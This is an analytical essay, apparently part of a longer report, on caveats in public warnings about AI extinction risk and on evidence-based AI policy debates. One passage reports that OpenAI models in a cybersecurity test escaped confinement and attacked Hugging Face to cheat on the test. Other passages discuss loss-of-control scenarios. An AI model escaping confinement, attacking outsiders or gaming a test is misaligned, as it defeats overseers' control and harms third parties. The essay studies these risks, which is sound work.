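None of these experiments measured reach. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, looked at what people chose to share. They collected English-language Twitter posts from November 2017 to January 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper", and used a language model to score how certain each one sounded. The main analysis covered about 2.16 million posts by 888,352 users.

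The team compared posts by the same user, because a famous scientist gets more shares than an unknown one whatever either of them writes. A post that was one standard deviation more uncertain than that user's average received about 4% fewer shares, after the team adjusted for features such as length and emotional language. Without those adjustments, the difference was about 2%. Users whose average post was one standard deviation more uncertain received about 10% fewer shares, but they may also have differed in other ways. Follower count was a much stronger predictor, with an increase of one standard deviation predicting 66% more shares.

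Even the comparison within users can't isolate the effect of the caveat. When users write that a treatment "may help", they are often describing a weaker or less striking result than when they write that it works, and people may prefer to share striking results.

To deal with this, Stavrova and colleagues ran an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite ten of the posts in a more certain and a less certain version, and each participant read five of each kind. Average willingness to share was about 3.3 on a seven-point scale for the certain versions and 3.0 for the uncertain ones (*d* = 0.22). The drop in trust in the message was larger (*d* = 0.39). People also expected others to find the uncertain versions less useful and less interesting, and both judgments were associated with lower willingness to share.

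But the experiment compared exaggeration with heavy hedging. One original post said a study showed a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids from protein. The certain version said the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and the uncertain version said it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" absorption. An honest scientist would usually write something between the two. Adding one accurate caveat to a plain statement probably hurts a speaker less than the measured difference suggests.

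The team also didn't study the television producers who controlled Schneider's airtime. A Twitter user can share a hedged post as easily as a bold one, but a scientist dropped by a producer loses the whole audience, not 4% of it. The results support Schneider's view that caveats reduce reach and suggest that the reduction on social media is modest, but they don't measure the loss of airtime he was describing.

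### What happens outside the experiment

Of the 28 experiments that Dries and colleagues reviewed, 27 used fictitious texts, according to Reporterzy.info, and almost all measured trust immediately after people read them. Outside an experiment, people hear the same scientists and institutions for years. They may get used to caveats, or they may tire of experts who never seem sure. Experiments that measure trust after a single reading can't show which is more likely.

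The experiments on caveats also don't include an opponent who exploits them. A caveat that does no harm on first reading might do some after a company has quoted it hundreds of times as a reason to wait. But a scientist who leaves the caveat out lets the opponent accuse them of hiding it. In the oil industry's survey on the Kyoto treaty, many people said that scientific doubt would affect their views, which suggests that the first danger is real. But people often misjudge what would change their minds, and the survey did not test whether candour by the scientists would have made the doubt more or less effective.

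None of these experiments was about AI, and no published experiment appears to vary the caveats in a warning about AI risk and measure trust or sharing. The results most favourable to candour come from subjects such as unemployment and sea level, where experts can calculate a range. People who warn of catastrophic AI risk usually have to admit that experts disagree and that nobody has the data to calculate the odds. In the experiments on other subjects, open disagreement was among the more damaging things to admit. The evidence on admitting gaps in knowledge that nobody can quantify is mixed. Guo's review found a slight gain in credibility, while Howe's experiment found a loss of trust.

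## How does the bind fall on people who warn about AI?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Within three days his warning had more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

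The press mostly quoted one post, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but say in private that they are afraid.

Schneider worried that caveats would keep scientists off the air, whereas Coxon described people who hedge to protect their reputations. If Coxon is right, the wish to be effective can push AI insiders to add caveats that understate what they believe, because someone who sounds calm is easier to take seriously.

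Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. But they all worked at Anthropic, and Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was too broad even by his own account, since he wrote in the same series of posts that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

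### How a possibility became a date

Coxon's "could" gave no probability and would be true of either a one-in-a-thousand chance or an even one. Most of the headlines kept the word, but the Daily Beast attributed Coxon's date to two people who hadn't given it. Its article *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Only Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade. Hubinger had written about the next ten years, and Marks about "the next few years".

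The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dropped the "could" from the title of his rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He told readers that this would not happen by 2030, but Coxon had not predicted that it would. In the text, Marcus reported Coxon's claim more accurately, writing that the species "might not" be here in five years.

The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains why adding a date changes a claim. Predicting that dangerous capabilities will exist by 2030 is different from predicting human extinction by then, which also requires separate arguments that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will kill everyone.

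Coxon's own wording also became stronger in interviews. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In a *Time* interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he called AI escaping human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act. This is a much stronger claim than "could", because a default trajectory is what the speaker expects to happen, but it is about losing control, not extinction.

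He also told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. This caveat would have fitted easily into a post. It would hardly have weakened his warning, which was about future systems, and it would have reassured anyone who thought he meant the chatbot on their phone.

Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was one person's estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation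 of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The outsiders may be hearing the researcher correctly. The comparison with Boeing is fair if the researcher would make decisions based on that 10%. But if the researcher only means that nobody knows, a number is a poor way to say so, because people will assume it was calculated.

### The trouble with scenarios

Many people who read Coxon's posts wanted to know how AI would kill everyone. One reply in RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) complained that those who warn of doomsday "can't quite seem to be specific" about it. Coxon accepted that he needed to work on this. Later that month he wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as quoted in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

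People who warn about AI face this bind partly because adding details to a scenario makes it less likely but easier to imagine. A disaster in which an AI system designs a virus and persuades a laboratory to make it can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. A speaker who adds such details may therefore persuade more people of something less probable, and a sceptic can then find a flaw in that one story and dismiss the danger as a whole. But a speaker who leaves out the details sounds evasive.

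In his best-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. He used it to illustrate that a system could do great harm without malice if its makers gave it the wrong goal. Gulf News presents the story as a thought experiment, but someone who takes it for a forecast can easily dismiss it because no company is likely to give an AI that goal.

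Real incidents are easier to describe. The interview in The Bhutanese recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their confinement and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Coxon cited this as a reason to take loss of control seriously. The incident shows that AI systems can escape restrictions and attack outsiders without being told to, but not that they could do so against determined resistance or that the result could be extinction.

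The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. This was only partly fair, because he had urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions and had mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable. But most people who saw his warning don't work at an AI company, and he gave them much less to do.

### The case for saying it plainly

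Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks people who worry about AI hedge too much, much of it out of embarrassment. He argues that listeners notice how a speaker behaves, so someone who brings up extinction apologetically teaches them to treat it as shameful.

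Soares also objects to substituting a more respectable danger. A campaigner whose real worry is superintelligence may talk to a politician about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Soares thinks this often persuades no better, takes time away from the main subject, and confuses people trying to understand the worry. Listeners may also sense that the speaker is holding something back.

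Soares does not ask people to feign certainty. Suppose an official asks a researcher how bad the situation looks, and the researcher can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 25% or 90%. If the researcher talks only about that doubt, the official may conclude that nobody knows whether there is a problem. Soares would have the researcher start with what they are sure of, which is that companies are recklessly trying to build something they don't understand. This is good advice when the same action would be right at either figure, because a caveat about the exact number can then obscure a conclusion that doesn't depend on it.

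But people who share much of his worry have raised objections. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% may think that some ways of stopping AI development would make things worse, and so can't honestly say "stop" without explaining how. Treating a claim as obvious can also put off listeners who don't find it obvious. And repeating the title of Soares's book is candid only for people who believe it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely would be exaggerating, so people who follow a rule of candour will say different things depending on what they believe.

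Soares's claim that plain speech works rests mainly on experience, including conversations with elected officials. Past resignations suggest that plain speech isn't enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's warning with two earlier ones. Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". His warning was strongly worded, but it drew about 1 million views in two days, roughly a hundredth of Coxon's audience.

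Lichtenberg mostly credits the timing. By September many Americans were already angry about AI data centres and their effect on electricity bills. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Schneider worried in the summer of 1988 that repetition alone was making the link between the drought and global warming credible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right.

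### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend almost the opposite of what Soares does. They accept that AI might cause human extinction, but they think telling people so will not produce a public movement for regulation, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They cite the title of Soares's book as an example of a message that may catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

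An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

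This method ranks messages well, but some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The test also recorded which messages people picked, but not whether they went on to sign a petition or call a representative. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt that people who pick a message will also act on it. People cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

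The events of 2026 only partly fit the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. The response to Coxon is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, even though a view on X may mean only that someone scrolled past. Republicans and Democrats both reacted. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who has long called for AI safeguards, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* described an enormous surge in demand for regulation.

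On the other hand, the public already had a concrete grievance. Polls showed that a majority of Americans had turned against data centres by the spring, months before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face attack had also made loss of control less abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. Perhaps people can engage with the risk of extinction once they have seen something that resembles its beginning.

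One month is too short to test the team's main claim, that warnings of extinction had not produced *sustained* mobilisation. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* predicted that most people would shrug off the danger, as they have with nuclear weapons and rising seas.

A movement built on other worries might also demand rules, such as protections for children using chatbots, that are well worth having but do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue and so create support for broader measures. That could happen, but voters might equally be satisfied once they had the rules they asked for.

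### Reporting the disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and other experts, does what Schneider's first duty requires. According to Davila Montenegro's summary, it describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and treats the timing and nature of the danger as uncertain. The report also makes clear which claims rest on experiments and which on judgement.

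But few people finish such reports, and an official who reads only the summary depends on what its writers included, as readers of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table did. Rahmstorf's complaint about the lowest common denominator in climate assessments may apply here too, but nobody can check until the predictions about future systems can be tested.

An assessment and a resignation letter reach different people. Policymakers can use an assessment to decide what to investigate, but it is unlikely to make millions of voters ask for an investigation. The bind would be easier if speakers could rely on a short warning to lead people to a long, careful account. But Coxon's posts were followed mostly by interviews, in which he gave some of the missing caveats but also shorter timescales.

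### The charge of hype

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the extinction story comes from the AI industry. In his view, technology companies have spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men who make machines nobody else can understand, so when one of these men says his creation might kill everyone, people assume he must know. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He considers the numbers irrelevant, because arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 10% already accepts the industry's framing.

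Other critics suspect a commercial motive, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport read the insiders' candour as a threat.

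The commercial explanation fits Coxon badly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owns equity in OpenAI, but calling for a possible ban on improving models seems more likely to lower its value than to raise it. Hubinger's position is less clear, since he still works for Anthropic. Yet he also wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which would be a strange sales pitch to investors.

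The idea is also older than the companies. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Ball himself mentions, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That counts against the claim that the industry invented the story, though the companies may still have spread it and profited from it.

To find out whether the warnings are hype, one could use the test that exposed the oil companies and compare what executives say in private with what they say in public. If the fear is a sales technique, their private messages should show less worry than their public statements. Coxon says they are more worried in private, but outsiders can't check this without the messages. Even if he is right, that would show only that the fear is sincere. The executives could still be wrong, and people who join a company because they fear AI are likely to find that their colleagues agree with them.

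The companies' behaviour gives critics a better argument. TechCentral.ie points out that the firms calling on governments to act are often also pressing for a huge expansion of data centres. Insiders answer that if one company stopped, a less careful competitor would build the technology first. This may be true, and Coxon said that many of his colleagues believe it. But the belief is convenient, because it gives people who fear a technology a reason to keep well-paid jobs building it.

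Marcus criticises the warnings without questioning Coxon's motives, and he defended Coxon against false claims about his career. He distinguishes between what Coxon was in a position to know, such as how his colleagues at the two companies think and that they are afraid, and matters outside his expertise, such as whether an AI system could kill eight billion people. Marcus says the media rarely make this distinction. He also thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does. Davila Montenegro responds to this kind of worry by arguing that protecting people today is compatible with investigating severe future risks. That is true in principle, but politicians have limited time and may choose whichever is more dramatic.

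### How the problem differs from climate change

The bind is tighter for people who warn about AI than for climate scientists, because an honest warning about AI has to admit that nobody can calculate the odds of catastrophe. Climate researchers could compare a forecast from 1988 with decades of temperature measurements, and the forecasts' accuracy eventually became a reason to trust the people who made them. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check forecasts against. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do, including the length of software tasks they can complete, and these abilities have improved quickly. But as Davila Montenegro writes, turning such a trend into a date for a catastrophe requires an account of how one leads to the other, which the measurements don't provide.

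It also exposes a warner to the equivalent of Schneider's cool summer. If 2030 passes without disaster, many people will say that Coxon was wrong. He would be right to answer that he said only "could", but that probably wouldn't persuade them.

Experts also disagree more about AI than about climate change. A climate scientist can say that nearly all colleagues accept that people are warming the planet. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Davila Montenegro cites, many gave outcomes as bad as extinction a meaningful probability, but their answers varied widely. The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. Admitting this disagreement is likely to make a warner somewhat less credible. The warner also can't attribute the dissent to industry money, as climate scientists sometimes could, because people with similar jobs and interests are on both sides.

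Many of the people best known for warning about AI have helped to build it or own part of a company that does, whereas climate scientists did not usually work for coal companies. People who warn about AI therefore have one more thing to disclose. Their ties also make their warnings harder to interpret. Listeners could discount whatever a tobacco company said that helped to sell cigarettes, but they can't easily tell whether a frightening statement about AI helps the speaker's company, by making its product seem powerful, or hurts it, by inviting regulation.

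A resignation resolves some of that ambiguity. It takes a few seconds to report and gives listeners a reason to believe the speaker is sincere, which a long explanation might not. Schneider had no equivalent, and AI researchers who stay in their jobs have to be taken at their word. But a researcher can resign only once per job, and then loses the inside knowledge that made the warning worth hearing.

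Much of the relevant evidence is also inside the companies. Public agencies measure temperature and sea level, and Exxon's private forecasts, when they became public, matched what academics had already published. Outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Someone warning from inside a company may therefore be unable to show the evidence, and someone outside may not have seen it. Both have to ask for more trust than a climate scientist who can point to a public data set. Coxon, however, may have had no hidden finding to reveal. He told *Time* that no single discovery had made him leave, only the conclusions that progress was speeding up and was not under control.

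Schneider's original problem, too little airtime for caveats, has eased. Coxon did not need a television producer to give him twenty seconds, and he could have added as many caveats as he wanted to his posts on X. But readers share single posts and reporters quote single sentences, so caveats can still get lost. The caveat about current models reached the public through CNN, though Schneider expected that kind of programme to cut caveats.

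AI is also changing much faster than the climate. When Coxon resigned, the assessment by Bengio's team was only seven months old but did not cover the models he was worried about or the attack on Hugging Face. Schneider could say something brief on television and then spend years writing books that explained the doubts he had left out. People who expect a crisis within two years will feel much more pressure to omit their doubts.

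One advantage of the speed is that claims about the near future can soon be checked. Schneider was talking about the middle of the next century. Coxon said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and people will remember that then. He could have used this better by naming a milestone that would count for or against him, such as AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors by a certain month. Listeners who can't assess his argument could then have judged how reliable he is before the danger he fears arrives.

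## Are calls for more evidence about AI a way of delaying rules?

Some calls for more evidence about AI are probably a way of delaying rules, but no public document shows AI companies doing what the cigarette companies did. The best-known academic appeal for more evidence also asked companies to disclose more. The dispute is about *evidence-based AI policy*, the position that binding AI rules should wait until the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Supporters say that governments regulate badly when they don't understand a danger, while critics say this position resembles the tobacco industry's old demand for proof.

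### The fight over SB 1047

The two sides clashed in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to very large AI models and let the state's attorney general take legal action against their makers if a model caused a catastrophe, according to Government Technology.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made some of the most detailed objections in a letter to Wiener. Lofgren (2024) pointed out that the bill tied legal liability to safety tests and federal guidance that did not yet exist. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. She also expected developers to stop sharing their models openly if they were liable for what other people did with them. Her point about the missing tests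 is the strongest, because even if the danger is real, a company can't comply with a standard that hasn't been written.

Other opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and seven more House Democrats from California, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), on the website of the technology trade association NetChoice, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

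Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether the law should select models by their cost and the computing power used to build them, or by the risks they pose. He feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public false confidence. Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In a statement from his office, he said that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks were real and rising quickly.

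### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published the academic version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that a major law can do more harm than good if its drafters don't understand the risk it addresses.

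They expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted a system of early warnings "as soon as possible", with laboratory tests before release and reports of harm afterwards. They thought transparency requirements would help, and perhaps a registry of capable models. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what AI will do could still agree on how to respond to each development if it happens.

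Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a search engine gives someone planning a poisoning the same instructions as a chatbot, a rule for chatbots alone will prevent few poisonings.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that decades of law already apply to every computer system, and that lawmakers should go beyond it only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. He gave two examples of false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Others had predicted that faked videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful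 example of this. He also argued that restricting AI would have downsides, since it was already helping to drive cars and diagnose illness.

Casado's examples are a good reason to ask anyone who predicts a disaster for details, but they are weak evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 couldn't. He also claimed the support of "a highly respected collection of organized experts", apparently Bommasani's group. He took up the group's call to study marginal risk but left out the early warnings and transparency requirements it also wanted.

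In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the probability estimates used to support warnings about AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts. People who forecast extinction by AI have no comparable theory or past cases, so they rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%.

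A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell which of the two was better, assuming they forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 might be enough, but no person is likely to make that many either.

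They conclude that a government should not use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing models openly, because it owes the people who lose out an explanation they could reasonably accept. This is a strong argument against basing a burdensome rule on a particular percentage, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander, a reader, responded in the comments on AI Snake Oil to the claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. He objected that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

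### Why the existing evidence may mislead

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that the evidence available today is a skewed sample, so a government that relies on it will consistently overlook certain dangers.

Companies choose what to reveal about their AI systems. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. The assistant sometimes threatened users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other researchers could learn little from the episode.

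Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in the words and ideas the model associates with that group. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many standard tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A danger without precedent also leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes made it easier to ignore the engineers' warnings.

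The people who collect the evidence may have blind spots too. AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men, and many of their tests for fairness reflect Western concerns about race and gender. These tests can miss what matters in India, which has 22 official languages and divisions of caste and religion. Many researchers also depend on the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. An earlier study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for or taken money from big technology companies.

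All this makes a lack of evidence for a harm a poor reason to think the harm is absent, but it doesn't show that researchers understate the risks overall. Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite complaint, that people who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers or forecasters. Industry funding doesn't prove that researchers understate risks either, since the climate forecasts Exxon paid for were accurate.

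### Matched quotations and missing affiliations

Casper and colleagues then ask readers to guess where three quotations come from, with some of the subjects blacked out. The first is from a 1965 debate about tobacco, in which a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from 1990, when the physicist Fred Singer wrote of climate change that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom. They granted that the risks might justify a precaution, then added, "But current evidence suggests otherwise."

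The passages' similar wording doesn't show a similar motive. A surgeon who advises against an untested operation would use much the same words. With its subject blacked out and its source missing, the specific claim in the third passage also looks like a general refusal to act. In Lofgren's earlier letter to Wiener, nearly identical sentences are about open-source models only, and she gives her evidence. A federal agency had asked for public comments, considered the risks and advised the government to keep watching such models but not to restrict them for now. Schneider's critics had misrepresented him with similar cuts.

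The complaint about *A Path* is better founded. The version dated 24 September 2024 lists only universities and research institutes beside its 17 authors' names. Five of the 17 also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company. In October the group added a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", without naming those affiliations.

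Anyone reading an appeal for a high bar to regulation would want to know this. Still, the omission is very different from the secret funding of the tobacco campaigns. Casper and colleagues don't claim that a company paid for the statement, and the jobs were public knowledge. When Fortune (2024) mentioned the proposal that December, it introduced Li as the founder of the company World Labs. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies an intent they don't demonstrate. The two groups are also less hostile than that accusation suggests, since Casper's paper thanks Bommasani and Dawn Song, who also co-wrote *A Path*, for helpful discussions.

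### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues would begin with rules that generate the missing evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay the ban, but it is also a reason to require the label.

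They list 15 goals of the second sort. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, report their own risk assessments and those of independent testers, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare one company's safety documents with its competitors'. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

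They have good reason to want to compel this information rather than wait for companies to offer it, because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a flaw may be doing the right thing, but the email can help someone win a lawsuit against the company. Without a legal duty to keep records, a company that documents dangers is therefore easier to sue than one that doesn't.

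Companies may object that reporting is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. They also defend thresholds based on computing power for this purpose, because the worst result of a badly drawn one is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a registry but less so for independent testing, which could be expensive for a small company that the threshold covers by mistake.

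The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and Casper's group accepts that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule. They differ mainly over disclosure. Casper's group would require it at once, while Bommasani's wanted further study of which companies to cover and how much they should reveal, because they saw "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds in existing rules. Both groups could approve of parts of SB 1047, which protected whistleblowers, imposed liability, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Lofgren supported the whistleblower provisions and opposed most of the rest.

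### From the veto to new laws

In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for advice on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out of that request the following June. Five people who worked on it, including Bommasani and Li, had signed *A Path*.

They defined "evidence" broadly to include simulations, historical comparisons and reasoning from theory as well as observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Like Casper's group, they drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. They concluded from the tobacco case that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and from the oil case that outsiders should check it. They did not mean to suggest that AI companies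 had the same motives, and noted that many of them had called for transparency and published safety plans, though it was too early to know whether the companies would follow those plans.

They recommended public disclosure, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", a more favorable view than *A Path* had taken. They also reported that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft in March 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

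On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the earlier bill's rules on liability and shutting models down. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly about safety plans and incident reports.

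Most of this is process regulation as Casper's group defines it. The veto in California delayed binding rules on catastrophic risk by about a year and led to narrower ones. A year is short compared with the decades that tobacco companies gained, but AI models improved a great deal in that time. The substantive rules are still missing, and whether it was wise to leave them out depends on whether the new disclosures reveal a danger early enough to act on it.

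### Do AI companies behave like tobacco companies?

Exxon's public claims contradicted its own scientists' forecasts. The leading AI companies mostly look different from Exxon and from the cigarette companies of 1954, because they have published alarming findings themselves. The California report includes several from 2025. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its most advanced work, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed.

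But a company can warn of a danger and still fight a law that addresses it. Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and published its warning about cyberattacks a year later. Outsiders can't check Coxon's claim about executives' private fears, but if it is right, these executives understate the danger in public, as Exxon did, though to a lesser degree.

Concealed funding is harder to find here than open lobbying. Fortune reported that Casado told a conference in December 2024 that, as a venture capitalist, he "clearly" had a bias and should not drive the conversation about regulation. He added that on SB 1047 he "was actually driving" it. Because he disclosed his bias, the audience could discount what he said. His remarks also confirmed that an investor with money at stake had led much of the opposition to the bill. Government Technology noted that the House members' arguments appeared to echo those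 of large technology firms and venture capitalists. Lofgren may have agreed with them for her own reasons, and her letter cites independent research and a federal report to support its claims.

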